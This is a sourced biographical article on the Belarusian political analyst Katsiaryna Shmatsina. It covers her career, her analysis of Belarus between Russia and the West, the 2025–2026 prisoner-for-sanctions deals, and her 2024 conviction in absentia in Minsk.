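# Katsiaryna Shmatsina: career, publications and work on Russian influence operations

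## Education, posts and fellowships

Katsiaryna Shmatsina is a Belarusian political analyst who trained as a lawyer and writes on Belarusian foreign policy, Russia and European security. She grew up in Minsk, left Belarus in 2020 and now works in the Washington area. A Minsk court convicted her in absentia in July 2024, along with nineteen others. Newsday reported that the others included the head of the Belarus programme at Chatham House, the British foreign-affairs institute, and a researcher at the University of Strasbourg.

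Belarus lies between Russia and Poland and has about nine million people. Aliaksandr Lukashenka has ruled it since 1994. Shmatsina told the website E-International Relations in its *Interview* (2021) that the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which observes elections, had recognised none of the presidential votes since then as free and fair. In *Lukashenka's succession game* (2025), she writes that Lukashenka removed the two-term limit on the presidency in 2004 and claimed another victory in January 2025 with more than 86 per cent of the vote.

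Russia gives Lukashenka's government political and economic support and expects loyalty in return. Liubakova (2025), in *Minsk in Moscow's Grip*, describes Belarus as a Russian satellite and traces its dependence in the army, foreign policy, the economy, the media and education. From about 2015 to 2020, Lukashenka seemed to be distancing himself from Moscow. Western diplomats took this seriously enough to return to Minsk, though Liubakova calls it an illusion. Part of Shmatsina's early think-tank work dates from those years.

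The Central Election Commission gave Lukashenka more than 80 per cent of the vote in the presidential election of August 2020. Protests went on for months, and the police made more than 30,000 arrests, according to The Conversation's *Sham trial is Belarusian strongman's latest attempt to silence critics*. In *What Washington Wants from Minsk* (2025), Shmatsina argues that Lukashenka held on only because Vladimir Putin supported him. Until the summer of 2020, the authorities had targeted opposition politicians and protesters but mostly left political analysts alone. Afterwards, she wrote in *Watching My Trial for Seditious Conspiracy* (2024), they targeted anyone within reach. Lukashenka was still in power in September 2026, when Baranau (2026) saw no sign that the country was about to change, in *Europe should already start planning for a post-Lukashenka Belarus*.

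### Posts and degrees up to 2020

Most of the dates in Shmatsina's career come from short, usually undated biographical notes that her employers and hosts publish. The two most useful are from Chatham House, which lists her jobs by year in a directory of experts, and the Belarusian Institute for Strategic Studies (BISS), a think tank that employed her as an analyst, which gives years for her degrees and several of her fellowships.

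| Years | Post, degree or award | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Law degree | Belarusian State University, Minsk |
| 2013–2014 | Junior lawyer, then associate | Peterka & Partners, law firm |
| 2013–2015 | Editor | Adukacyja.Info |
| 2014–2015 | Programme officer | International Republican Institute |
| 2016 | Master's degree in international relations | Syracuse University, New York |
| 2016 | Civil Society Leadership Award | Open Society Foundations |
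| 2016–2018 | Programme associate, Section of International Law | American Bar Association |
| 2016–2018 | Contributing editor | International Models Project for Women's Rights |
| 2018 | Fellowship | Daniel Morgan Graduate School of National Security, Washington |
| June–July 2019 | Think Visegrad Fellowship | Polish Institute of International Affairs, Warsaw |
| From 2019 | Researcher | BISS |
| 2020 | Rethink.CEE Fellowship | German Marshall Fund of the United States |

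The BISS note is the only source for the years of the two degrees, the 2016 award and the 2018 fellowship, and for the months of the Warsaw stay. The other dates come from Chatham House, which gives only the year.

### From corporate law to policy work

Shmatsina entered law school planning to become a corporate lawyer. She told Cardinal News, a Virginia news site that profiled her in 2024, that she had not been particularly political before then. The teaching changed her outlook. She said that courses such as human rights disappeared from the curriculum, and that much of what remained prepared students to become officials who would not question the president. She insisted on speaking Belarusian, and the dean's office spoke to her several times about switching to Russian. While still a student, she volunteered for human rights organisations.

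Her first employer was a Minsk firm with many clients in the European Union. Her work included searching the treaties of the Eurasian Economic Union, a Russian-led economic bloc, for openings that clients could use. She came to see the treaties as a Kremlin tool for keeping neighbouring states under its influence. Through her clients' business, she also saw how much Belarusian law differed from EU law. At legal conferences she heard speakers repeat that the president was always right and play down the growing number of presidential decrees that overrode statutes. Outside work she volunteered for an opposition party and for groups that promote Belarusian language and culture.

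In her 2024 essay, she calls this a "double life" and says she gave it up because she wanted to work on a balanced foreign policy for Belarus and to study how far Putin's ambitions in the region went. She told Cardinal News, "I could not see my country pulled into this Russian sphere of influence."

Shmatsina left the law firm in 2014, and the first think-tank post on Chatham House's list dates from 2019. In between, she worked for two American organisations and took a master's degree. Her account in the 2021 interview fits these dates better than the essay, which could easily be read as describing a direct move from the firm to a think tank. In the interview, she said she first worked with UN agencies and foundations on governance projects and moved to think tanks later. She wrote the essay as a defendant's self-portrait and published it on 20 June 2024, the day before a hearing at which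 she thought the court might sentence her.

The first of the two American organisations, the International Republican Institute, is a non-profit that promotes democracy abroad. (Cardinal News misnames it the "International Republican Committee".) She worked for the American Bar Association, the professional association of lawyers in the United States, after Syracuse, and her hosts describe that job differently. The Lennart Meri Conference, an annual foreign-policy meeting in Tallinn, credited her in August 2021 with managing projects on democratic governance and the rule of law in Washington. BISS says only that she was "involved" in such projects at the country offices of the United Nations Development Programme. Her job title, programme associate, fits the BISS wording better, though an associate can run projects.

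She was also an unpaid adviser to the World Bank on Belarus for its reports *Doing Business* and *Women, Business and the Law*, and sat on the board of the Belarusian Organization of Working Women. Neither role has a firm date. Cardinal News places both after her return to Belarus from the United States. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, still describes both roles in the present tense in a note about her that lists only one publication, from March 2024.

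### Think tanks in Minsk and in exile

Shmatsina returned to Belarus after studying in the United States, though no account gives the year, and was in Minsk when the 2020 protests began. In the summer of 2019 she stayed in Warsaw through Think Visegrad, a joint programme of think tanks from Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. The Polish Institute of International Affairs, which researches foreign policy, hosted her there.

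Shmatsina worked on Belarusian foreign policy and regional security at BISS, an independent Belarusian think tank based in Lithuania. She describes herself as one of the inconvenient voices of the thaw. When European diplomats at panel discussions proposed focusing on economic and technical cooperation, she reminded them of the protests the regime had broken up in 2006 and 2010 and of the opponents who had disappeared in the 1990s. She wondered whether it was safe to have the fee for an article paid into a Belarusian bank account, and whether listing income from a visiting fellowship in Berlin on her tax return would attract the attention of the Belarusian security service, still called the KGB. Her hosts' notes do not mention the Berlin fellowship, and she does not give its year or institution.

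Her starting date at BISS is less certain than the directory entry suggests. In *What Washington Wants from Minsk*, she recalls the diplomatic thaw that followed 2015 and says she was working in an independent think tank "at the time", but Chatham House lists her at the American Bar Association for much of that period. The two accounts agree if she means the end of the thaw, in 2019 and 2020; otherwise she held an earlier think-tank post that the directory omits. Lawfare's author note credits her with "over a decade of experience in Belarusian and European think tanks", which is harder to reconcile with a start in 2019. The Renew Democracy Initiative, an American pro-democracy organisation, refers more broadly to over a decade of combined work with think tanks, international NGOs and democracy support, which fits the record.

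No source gives the date Shmatsina left BISS. The Lennart Meri Conference still listed her as a research fellow there on 25 August 2021, and by June 2024 she was writing about BISS in the past tense, so she probably left between those dates. Chatham House lists the post as running to the "present" and lasting five years, which would date the entry to about 2024. But it also lists the one-year Rethink.CEE Fellowship as current after four years, so the entry is out of date.

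Shmatsina held a ReThink.CEE Fellowship from the German Marshall Fund, an American foundation and think tank. The fund's *ReThink.CEE Fellowship* page describes a year-long, non-resident programme, launched in late 2017, for younger policy experts from Central and Eastern Europe. Fellows choose a policy problem in the region and research it from wherever they live. They receive a stipend, travel and research money, workshops on policy writing and help with media exposure, and the fund publishes their results as policy papers, according to a German Marshall Fund leaflet (2026). Shmatsina studied how technological rivalry and geopolitics intersect. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, dates the fellowship to 2020, and E-International Relations still described it as current in February 2021, so it probably ran across the two years.

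Shmatsina left Minsk for Kyiv in 2020, during the protests. She then spent about three years in Europe, where she continued her research and, in her words, "at times" advised Belarusian opposition politicians in exile. The best known of these is Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, who stood against Lukashenka in 2020 after the authorities jailed her husband and other leading candidates. The Warsaw Security Forum, a conference on European security, lists Shmatsina as "Associated Analyst" in Tsikhanouskaya's office. The listing is undated, but it also mentions the Rethink.CEE Fellowship, which suggests 2020 or 2021. Elsewhere she is described only as a consultant to the "democratic forces", and "at times" suggests occasional advice more than a staff job. The distinction matters somewhat because the prosecution later linked all twenty defendants to Tsikhanouskaya.

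Cardinal News reports that in these years she was also a visiting fellow at the European Values Center for Security Policy, a Czech think tank, and lectured at a German university. The university is probably the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt an der Oder, since the Lennart Meri Conference lists guest lectures by her there, as well as at Georgetown and Syracuse. None of her biographical notes give a date for the Czech fellowship. The conference's short note from August 2021 does not mention it, so it may have come later, but the note also omits several of her earlier posts.

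### Virginia Tech, Lawfare and the Renew Democracy Initiative

Shmatsina told Cardinal News that a doctorate seemed the logical next step once her work had become better known, and that Washington was a good place for foreign policy. She met someone from Virginia Tech at a conference and enrolled there. She has not published the year, but she writes in her essay that she spent about three years in Europe after her departure in 2020, which points to 2023. She also writes that by June 2024 she had already been away from the programme for six months to deal with her asylum application, so she must have enrolled by the end of 2023. She had no American work permit when she wrote the essay, which helps to explain why no new post appears in the first half of 2024.

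According to the Renew Democracy Initiative, her PhD programme is in governance and her topic is governance in hybrid regimes (which mix elections with authoritarian rule) and authoritarian ones. It is unclear when she returned to her studies. Cardinal News described her as on sabbatical shortly before Scholars at Risk (2024), a network that defends threatened academics, called her a doctoral researcher in its July 2024 list of those convicted. Lawfare and the Renew Democracy Initiative both write in undated notes that she is "currently pursuing" the doctorate. Neither gives a thesis title or an expected completion year, and there is no announcement of a finished degree.

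Shmatsina is the Eurasia fellow at Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, and works on Belarus, Russia and international security. Her Lawfare author note does not show when the fellowship began, because the same text appears under her old and new articles. When Lawfare's editor in chief interviewed her on 27 June 2024 for *Watching My Trial for Seditious Conspiracy with Katsiaryna Shmatsina and Benjamin Wittes* (2024), the introduction called her a political analyst and think tanker and did not mention a fellowship. By 26 August 2025 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, was identifying her as Lawfare's Eurasia fellow under her article on Lukashenka's succession, so she began between those dates. She also used the title as host of Lawfare's *NATO's Eastern Flank* (2025), a podcast episode of 29 October 2025 on Lithuania's security.

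She is also a Frontline Fellow of the Renew Democracy Initiative. Its *Frontline Fellows* page describes a network of more than a hundred dissidents from over forty countries who support one another and tell their stories to audiences in the United States and other democracies. The title is therefore closer to membership of a network than to a research post. The organisation does not say when she became a fellow, but its note on her already mentions the prosecution.

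Lawfare and the Renew Democracy Initiative both list Shmatsina as a fellow and describe her doctorate as under way, but these notes may be out of date as of late 2026. The most recent dated source confirming the Lawfare post is the October 2025 podcast, and the most recent for the doctorate is the July 2024 Scholars at Risk list.

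## Her analysis of Belarus between Russia and the West

Shmatsina writes about Belarus as a small state whose choices depend on what larger powers want. In her February 2021 interview with E-International Relations, she said that political analysts often focus too narrowly on their own country's bilateral relations and miss the rivalry among great powers. She was most drawn to the view of world order held by John Mearsheimer, an American realist scholar who expects the United States and China each to lead a separate bloc.

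The available sources give only a topic or title for much of her writing around the 2020 election. The introduction to the interview mentions her analyses of the post-election crisis, of what the American elections meant for Belarus, and of Belarus's part in the Eastern Partnership, an EU programme for former Soviet neighbours. The Wilson Center lists her as one of nine contributors to an expert analysis, *The Belarus Election and its Aftermath*. Her BISS profile lists research interests but no papers. The Renew Democracy Initiative says her work appears in *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times* and *Foreign Policy*, which could mean articles she wrote or articles that quote her. According to Cardinal News, many of her policy articles are not in English.

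### The 2021 interview

Although Lukashenka depended on Russian support, Shmatsina saw signs in 2021 that Moscow was tired of him. There was informal talk of a new pro-Russian party in Belarus, and she thought the unrest might be a good time for the Kremlin to look for a replacement. The opposition wanted the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe to mediate, but she thought Putin would be less likely to agree as his relations with the West worsened.

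She recommended that Belarus, if it became a democracy, be neutral and balance between East and West, partly out of fear of Russia. A miscalculation could provoke an attack to which Belarusians were "vulnerable and unprotected", so the country's democratic leaders stressed good relations with Moscow. A year later, Russian troops invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarusian territory.

She called the change in public opinion since 2020 "irreversible". Belarusians who wanted democracy had discovered that they were the majority, and she expected this to make the authoritarian system unviable in the long run. She did not expect a quick collapse, because Lukashenka could still rely on the state apparatus and repression. She compared Belarus more to Latvia and Lithuania in 1991, when crowds faced Soviet force, than to Ukraine during the Maidan revolution.

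The claim about opinion is hard to check. In 2025 she cited a dozen years of polls in which the share of Belarusians who wanted full political integration with Russia was usually below 10 per cent, while a strong majority preferred friendly relations without unification. But those polls began well before 2020, so they are evidence of a lasting preference for independence more than of a change caused by the protests. They also measure views of Russia, and someone can oppose a merger and still support Lukashenka.

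### Who might follow Lukashenka

By August 2025 Shmatsina was paying more attention to the ruling elite. Lukashenka had just told *Time* magazine that he did not intend to run for president again. In her Atlantic Council article on the succession, Shmatsina advised readers not to take this seriously because he had said it dozens of times. After the 2020 vote he promised to reduce the powers of the presidency and prepare the way for a successor, but did neither. In 2022 he gave broad but vague powers to the All-Belarusian People's Assembly, a gathering of officials, local leaders and selected citizens, and granted himself immunity. These changes would have let him step down and keep his influence, but she thinks he has shelved the plan. He also had a motive for sounding reasonable in 2025, since he was offering to mediate between Washington and Putin and hoped for sanctions relief in return.

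Much of the speculation about who will succeed Lukashenka concerns his youngest son, Nikolai, who was twenty at the time. Shmatsina thinks the eldest, Viktar, is the more plausible heir. Viktar has been national security adviser, has informally supervised the security forces and handles relations with Gulf states. She judges an heir by whether he could hold off ambitious rivals, whatever his father wants. She warns that the insider accounts she uses cannot be verified. Some also weaken the case for Viktar, because her sources say that Lukashenka relies more on an old associate, Viktar Sheiman, perhaps because he doubts his son's loyalty.

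If the family loses control, she expects senior officials to bargain over the succession and thinks it will matter little who wins. Moscow could accept their choice if the new ruler was loyal, or install its own candidate through a staged election or a takeover like the one in Crimea. She sees little reason for Russia to annex Belarus, since it already controls the country and benefits from the appearance of independence. If Russia tried, she writes, the Belarusian army "wouldn't stand a chance" and the West would probably not respond harshly. She was more optimistic in an earlier media comment, which the expert directory eksperty.org lists without a date, saying that any intervention by Putin would meet "huge pushback", though she may have meant popular resistance.

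The constitution now requires presidential candidates to have lived in Belarus continuously for the past twenty years, which excludes the exiles. Shmatsina thinks voters could still unite behind someone inside the country, perhaps a recently released prisoner. In 2020 some diplomats and police officers broke with the regime, and a former prime minister condemned the violence. She takes this as a sign that part of the elite might negotiate, though she admits that the known cases are not a critical mass.

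She sees Moscow as the larger obstacle. In 2020 the democratic forces promised the Kremlin constructive cooperation if it withdrew its support from Lukashenka, but the Kremlin saw a democratic Belarus as an unacceptable loss of control. This also complicates the neutrality she recommended in 2021, because a neutral, democratic Belarus would need at least Moscow's tolerance, and she does not explain how to obtain it.

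### Her forecast of another thaw

In the 2021 interview, Shmatsina forecast that if Lukashenka stayed in power, Belarus would become excessively dependent on Russia, integrate further into Russian-led organisations and turn to China for alternatives. She said there could eventually be another wave of "normalization" with the West, with sanctions lifted and high-level contacts restored, until the next major protest and crackdown.

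Two-thirds of Belarusian exports now go to Russia, and the two countries' military command systems are increasingly integrated, according to Astapenia's 2026 Chatham House paper, *Transforming Belarus from a Russian asset to a buffer state*.

In the thaw that followed, Minsk and Washington began confidential talks in late 2024 and moved on to public meetings and phone calls in 2025 (Preiherman, 2025, *U.S.–Belarus Bilateral Dialogue Slowly Resuming*). Shmatsina examined the opening months of the new U.S. policy in *What the New U.S. Foreign Policy Means for Belarus* (2025). A German journal published the same analysis under the title *Was die neue US-Außenpolitik für Belarus bedeutet*. The main source for the 2026 deals is an Associated Press report on ABC News, *Belarus frees 25 prisoners in exchange for the US lifting some sanctions* (2026). The table lists the main releases these sources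 describe.

| Date | Prisoners Minsk freed | Sanctions Washington eased | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Siarhei Tsikhanouski, husband of the opposition leader, and 13 others | None reported | Shmatsina |
| December 2025 | 123, including leaders of the 2020 protests and a Nobel Peace Prize winner | Limited relief | Astapenia |
| March 2026 | 250 | Two state banks, the Finance Ministry and the top potash producers | ABC News |
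| September 2026 | 25 | Two companies | ABC News |

In early October 2026, Foreign Minister Maksim Ryzhenkov said that Minsk was taking steps towards a meeting between Lukashenka and Donald Trump, according to Lenta.ru's *В МИД Белоруссии рассказали об организации встречи Трампа и Лукашенко* (2026).

Shmatsina was therefore right about the United States but, so far, mostly wrong about Europe. In a German Marshall Fund briefing, Shraibman (2026) calls the EU's approach "essentially frozen", with sanctions still expanding and relations with Poland and Lithuania especially turbulent. One exception was an April 2026 swap with Poland that freed the journalist Andrzej Poczobut and nine others.

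The forecast was also fairly safe, because Belarus had already gone through a short thaw in 2009 and 2010 and a longer one after 2014, and she gave no date for the next. The circumstances were less predictable, since Lukashenka had kept some distance from Russia's wars during the earlier thaws and refused to recognise the annexation of Crimea in 2014. This time Washington eased sanctions while Belarusian state companies were repairing Russian military equipment.

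### The dispute over engagement

Shmatsina wrote her analysis of American policy on 1 July 2025, ten days after Tsikhanouski's release. She thought a limited exchange of prisoners for sanctions relief was conceivable, and she valued the negotiating channel. But she objected to treating such deals as the start of liberalisation. The authorities were making new arrests while releasing prisoners, and exiled activists could not safely return. She also warned that easing sanctions could reduce what Russia pays to sustain Lukashenka's government.

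The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, published the opposing case in its May 2024 brief, *Rethinking the U.S.–Belarus Relationship*. The argument is based on Lukashenka's long habit of playing Russia and the West against each other. In 2009, when Russia banned Belarusian dairy products, he opened talks with the EU on milk standards. When Russia suspended oil deliveries in early 2020, he planned to buy American crude. On this view, Western sanctions after the 2020 election ended the balancing act and left him with nobody to turn to but Putin, who lent him $1.5 billion.

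The Quincy Institute recommends a partial reset. The United States would renounce regime change and stop training Lukashenka's opponents, and Belarus would promise not to let anyone use its territory to attack NATO. Washington would then lift sanctions in stages and resume energy trade. The institute acknowledges that Belarus has no clear path to full neutrality in the foreseeable future. In a follow-up, Episkopos (2025) adds that engagement could stabilize NATO's eastern flank and let the United States reduce its military presence in Europe.

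Shmatsina and the Quincy Institute disagree about the cause of repression. The institute argues that human rights improve when relations warm, and cites the prisoner releases that preceded the end of EU sanctions in 2016. Shmatsina describes repression as a pre-emptive strike by a ruler who lacks legitimacy and fears his own people, so Western policy has little to do with it. The events of 2020 support her view. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo visited Minsk that February, near the high point of the thaw, and the mass arrests began six months later.

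The institute is more convincing when it says that isolation increased Lukashenka's dependence on Russia, though his own conduct did much to cause that isolation. Astapenia points out that Western governments imposed their broader sanctions only after Belarus forced down an airliner carrying an opposition activist, pushed migrants towards its neighbours' borders and helped Russia invade Ukraine.

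Astapenia, one of Shmatsina's co-defendants in the Minsk trial, accepts much of her description of the regime but still favours engagement. He wants Belarus to become a buffer between Russia and NATO again, as he says it was in the 2000s and 2010s. He proposes conditional sanctions relief, measures to deter Russia from using Belarusian territory, and support for people in both the democratic movement and the regime who want a more independent country. Shmatsina likewise regards support for civil society and independent media as a matter of security, and criticises the Trump administration for cutting that support.

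Shmatsina and Astapenia differ on how much Lukashenka can decide for himself. Shmatsina wrote in July 2025 that any cooperative gesture from Minsk probably came on Moscow's instructions. She softened this in August, writing that it was often unclear whether Minsk acted independently or under pressure. In November, at Washington's request, Lukashenka freed 31 Ukrainians, some of whom had worked against Russian forces in Belarus. Astapenia finds it hard to imagine that this was the Kremlin's idea. He also notes that Belarus invited American observers to its joint exercise with Russia in September 2025. Both examples suggest that Shmatsina's July claim was too strong. But freeing prisoners does Russia little harm, and neither example shows that Lukashenka could refuse if Putin wanted to attack from Belarus again.

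Other Belarusian writers were having the same debate in autumn 2025. Valery Kavaleuski, writing for the Atlantic Council, called for new approaches because the policies of 2020 had not stopped Belarus from becoming more dictatorial. Two weeks later, Liubakova replied on the same site that concessions in exchange for the release of prisoners rewarded hostage-taking and would strengthen Lukashenka's grip on power.

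The prisoner numbers support Shmatsina's warning about new arrests. In June 2025 Liubakova put the number of political prisoners still in jail at 1,172. The deals of December 2025 and March 2026 freed 373 people, which should have left fewer than 800, yet the human rights group Viasna counted 887 in September 2026. This estimate is rough, because Viasna may add older cases to its list and some of those freed may never have been on it. But it suggests that the authorities jailed dozens of new political prisoners, and probably more, while the deals were under way. In February 2021 Shmatsina had given the total as 228.

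The thaw shows little sign of having loosened Russia's hold. According to *In the bear's paw*, an August 2026 paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, Russia is moving its military deeper into Belarus and drawing the country further into its nuclear strategy. Shraibman had outlined three scenarios for 2026, and events by October came closest to the second, in which relations with Washington thaw further, relations with the EU stay frozen, and Minsk frees many prisoners without real reform. That is also close to the limited bargain Shmatsina considered possible. The Warsaw Security Forum has linked Shmatsina with the office of Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, who thanked the Americans in September 2026 but said the aim should be "to empty the prisons, not to rehabilitate the dictatorship".

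### How American officials see her work

Shmatsina's analysis of Russia's "soft annexation" of Belarus, the crackdown there and the country's role in the war was "well known and received in U.S. government circles focused on the region", according to Michael Cicere, a senior policy adviser at the US Helsinki Commission, a government body that monitors human rights and security in Europe. He emailed this statement to Cardinal News for its 2024 profile of her, while she was on trial.

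Cicere was describing her reputation and did not name a paper, a decision she had influenced, or any testimony by her to the commission. His view of Belarus is also starker than hers. He calls the government a "hand puppet" and says Russia has annexed the country de facto, whereas she leaves open how far Lukashenka acts for himself. The circles he mentions are probably small, since Shmatsina writes in her July 2025 analysis that many people in Washington hardly distinguish Belarus from Russia.

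## The trial in absentia and her account of it

Some of Shmatsina's colleagues left Belarus in 2020, but she told Cardinal News that she was "hoping to stay, planning to stay". She had long known that the KGB collected information about her. The police, however, did not start breaking into analysts' homes until that summer.

### Her departure from Minsk

The election made her more visible. She wrote commentaries for the Kennan Institute, a Washington centre for research on Russia and its neighbours, and for the German Marshall Fund, and she spoke on Euronews and BBC radio. The team of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny asked her to record commentaries before the vote because it expected the authorities to block the internet. Meanwhile, the police were targeting people she knew. In her essay, Shmatsina mentions a Radio Liberty commentator who had a gun pressed to his temple and a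 television journalist who suffered internal bleeding after a kick to the stomach. A van, probably belonging to the police, parked outside her house.

She decided that she had become prominent enough to be arrested, but that she wasn't important enough for a foreign government to rescue her. She contrasts herself with Vital Shkliarau, a Belarusian-born consultant who had worked on an Obama campaign and whom the authorities in Minsk released after a call from Secretary of State Mike Pompeo.

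She left because officers at the airport detained a foreign colleague, a policy analyst who was coming to Minsk to meet her. They seized his phone and asked him, among other things, about the meeting with her in his Google calendar. She was in a café when she heard. She spent the night at someone else's home, wiped her electronic devices and left them behind, then ordered a car to the airport. The driver asked why she was leaving the city during the protests. She chose Kyiv because she could fly there without a visa, and did not feel safe until she had landed.

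Both published versions of this story come from her, and neither names the colleague or gives the date. She admits in the essay that nobody arrested her and that her fear of surveillance could sound paranoid. But a few months later the authorities began arresting journalists and human rights defenders as they tried to leave or return. She thinks she got out while the security services were still content to let critics go.

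### The charges

On 24 January 2024, Belarus's Investigative Committee opened a "special investigation" into twenty people living abroad. The Kyiv Independent described them as analysts, sociologists and economists who had commented for independent Belarusian media. According to RFE/RL's *Belarus Sentences 'Tsikhanouskaya's Analysts' To Lengthy Terms In Absentia*, the committee accused them of helping to develop and carry out "the concept of destructive activities aimed at harming the national security" of Belarus, and of stirring up enmity in society.

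Belarus had allowed such proceedings against citizens abroad only since 2022. In the UN's *Belarus* (2025), independent human rights experts cite civil society reports that the authorities used the proceedings against 18 people in 2023 and 110 in 2024. The analysts' case would account for almost a fifth of the 2024 total.

The authorities designated the defendants an extremist group under the name "Tsikhanouskaya's Analysts". Viasna's *The case of Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya's analysts* (2024) lists the charges, which concerned the 2020 election campaign and the period after it. The court convicted the defendants on all charges.

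| Article of the Criminal Code | Offence | Defendants |
|---|---|---|
| 357, part 1 | Conspiracy to seize state power by unconstitutional means | All twenty |
| 361-1, part 3 | Joining an extremist group in order to commit an extremist crime | All twenty |
| 361, part 3, with 16, part 6 | Assisting public calls for actions that harm national security | All twenty |
| 130, part 3, with 16, part 6 | Assisting a group in inciting social hatred | All twenty |
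| 361-1, part 1 | Leading an extremist group | Aliaksandr Dabravolski, an adviser to Tsikhanouskaya |

According to Shmatsina's essay, penalties under Article 357 range from eight years in prison to death, but the maximum under part 1 is twelve years. She thought she might get more than twelve years because of the other charges.

Shmatsina told Cardinal News, "I was just doing my work as a policy analyst", by which she meant writing policy papers and doing open-source research, as a think-tank analyst in Washington would. She added that some of the alleged conspirators had not known one another before the investigation. Her co-defendant Alesia Rudnik, who runs a Belarusian think tank, confirms this in the Atlantic Council's *I was sentenced to ten years in absentia*.

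Besides her research, Shmatsina advised exiled politicians and was listed as an analyst in Tsikhanouskaya's office. This gave the authorities more reason to link her with Tsikhanouskaya than they had for some of the other defendants, whom Scholars at Risk describes as independent scholars with no such tie. But advising an opposition leader is ordinary political work and does not show that anyone plotted to seize power.

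### The trial and the verdict

The trial opened at the Minsk Regional Court on 31 May 2024 under Judge Uladzimir Areshka. Shmatsina says no one served her notice. She and the others learned of the charges from the news and found the trial date by routinely checking court websites.

The state assigned each defendant a lawyer. Shmatsina never met hers, and she says none of the lawyers answered the defendants' calls or emails. The lawyer for Hanna Liubakova, a journalist among the twenty, refused to send her documents, and the court would not let her appear by video, according to the historian David Marples in The Conversation. Belarusian law does not require state-appointed lawyers to communicate with clients tried in absentia, and the UN experts say these lawyers routinely refuse to do so.

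The hearings were supposedly open to the public, but the defendants could not find anyone willing to risk police intimidation by attending. Fourteen of them issued a statement at the start of the trial. The UN experts say Belarus does not publish judgments in such cases, so outsiders cannot tell which of Shmatsina's articles or meetings the prosecutors used against her. The Prosecutor General's Office named the offences and sentences when it announced the convictions, but no specific acts, according to Interfax's *Supporters of ex-Belarusian presidential candidate Tikhanovskaya given prison sentences in absentia* (2024).

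On 1 July the court sentenced Shmatsina to ten years in prison, without a fine. Thirteen others received the same term. Dabravolski received eleven and a half years and a fine of 240,000 roubles, about 68,400 euros. The remaining five received eleven years each, and four of them were also fined, up to 1.6 million roubles. The sentences total 206 and a half years. They differ so little that the court probably paid limited attention to what each person had done.

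The Supreme Court rejected the appeals on 8 October 2024. The Belarusian Association of Journalists names Shmatsina among those whose appeals failed, in a statement republished by the free-expression network IFEX (2024). Scholars at Risk says that only some of the twenty appealed. Either way, the sentences are now in force. The authorities also seized the defendants' apartments, houses and land in Belarus "to ensure compensation for the damage caused", though the association does not say whether Shmatsina owned any. Later that month the security services put the twenty on a list of people involved in terrorism, and the Ministry of Internal Affairs added them to its list of extremists.

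Since none of the defendants was in Belarus, the case mainly affected their links with home. Marples thinks the government wanted to cut those links, and several defendants told him privately that officials had visited and threatened their relatives. Hanna Krasulina, Tsikhanouskaya's press secretary and also a defendant, saw no logic in the choice of names beyond frightening as many people as possible. Viasna told the EU's asylum agency, the EUAA, that the authorities seem to choose cases for their deterrent effect and may also consider whether they can confiscate property.

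### Responses abroad

On the day the trial opened, the US Embassy to Belarus called the case "yet another attack on human rights and free speech", the news agency Pozirk reported. Council of Europe Secretary General Marija Pejčinović Burić condemned the charges as spurious the same day, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Council of Europe Secretary General condemns trial in absentia* (2024).

After the verdict, she said in the Council of Europe's *Situation in Belarus* (2024) that the court had acted "in manifest contempt of due process" and that some of those convicted were partners of the organisation. In *Long prison sentences for Belarusian opposition experts violate free speech* (2024), the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (ODIHR) called on Belarus to revoke the sentences.

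Washington's response to the verdict was less specific. Secretary of State Antony Blinken issued a statement on 3 July, Belarus's independence day, but JURIST's *Belarus free speech and judicial independence in peril* (2024) describes it only as an expression of solidarity with people fighting for freedom in Belarus. The US State Department's *2024 Country Reports on Human Rights Practices* notes that Belarus prosecuted analysts in absentia for contributing to independent media, but does not name the case. It treats politically motivated trials of exiles as a form of transnational repression, in which a government pursues its opponents in other countries. Shmatsina's author note at Lawfare says that the State Department recognised her trial as politically motivated, and the embassy's statement is the best support for that claim.

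Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Belarus 2024* lists the sentences under unfair trials. But it calls all twenty defendants "affiliated with" Tsikhanouskaya. That is close to the prosecution's description and conflicts with the Scholars at Risk account.

Belarus continued to try people in absentia despite foreign criticism. In February 2025 it extended these proceedings to more offences, including "discrediting the Republic of Belarus". The EUAA reports at least 30 convictions in absentia that year, well below the 2024 figure. By March 2026 the official list of people facing such proceedings had 169 names.

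### "Watching My Trial for Seditious Conspiracy"

Shmatsina wrote her Lawfare essay for American readers, and it appeared eleven days before the verdict. She begins by listing the accusations against her, then says that she is not a January 6 defendant. US prosecutors had charged leaders of the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 with seditious conspiracy, so her list leads readers to picture a rioter before they learn that she is a think-tank analyst.

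She soon stops writing as "I" and asks who "this great threat to the Belarusian republic" might be. For most of the essay she then refers to herself in the third person, usually as "your threat to national security", where "your" attributes the description to the prosecutors. She uses the phrase when describing harmless details, such as her top marks in criminal law, her worries about a tax return and the single pair of shoes she took when she fled, which makes the accusation look more absurd each time.

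Writing in the third person also lets her describe herself much as a character witness would. The court gave her no chance to speak, so the essay serves as her defence statement. She switches to "we" when she describes the danger to analysts in 2020. At the end she returns to "I", addresses Judge Areshka by name and invites the prosecutors to choose any sentence they like, since "I won't be there to serve it."

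She argues that the Belarusian government has kept courts, statutes and defence lawyers but removed the protection they should give the accused. She sarcastically marvels at the "super-lawyers" assigned to the case, some of whom also practise family or real estate law. Lawyers who do defend political clients lose their licences or go to prison, as happened to Maksim Znak, a graduate of her university who was then serving ten years. She writes that her law school professors admired the Soviet troikas as efficient justice. These were secret police panels that passed sentence without a normal trial. Some of her former professors later joined a government advisory council and called for tougher penalties for extremism, one of the offences in her case.

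Shmatsina says that before 2024 no court had told her that her work was illegal, so she had to judge the danger from rumours, arrests of colleagues and the feeling that someone was following her. When she heard about the charges she felt "an ironic sense of relief", because she no longer had to wonder whether she had been too cautious. She similarly told Marples that she now knew not to go back.

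The essay is most reliable on how the authorities ran the trial, since Rudnik, Liubakova and the UN experts all support her account. She could not respond to the evidence against her because she had not seen any. She exaggerates when she writes that every independent journalist and scholar in Belarus has either fled or gone to prison. In its report for 2024, the State Department says that a few small independent outlets were still working in the country, though they censored themselves.

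In a Lawfare podcast interview a week later, Shmatsina and Benjamin Wittes also discussed the history of Lukashenka's rule, his ties with Russia and her search for asylum.

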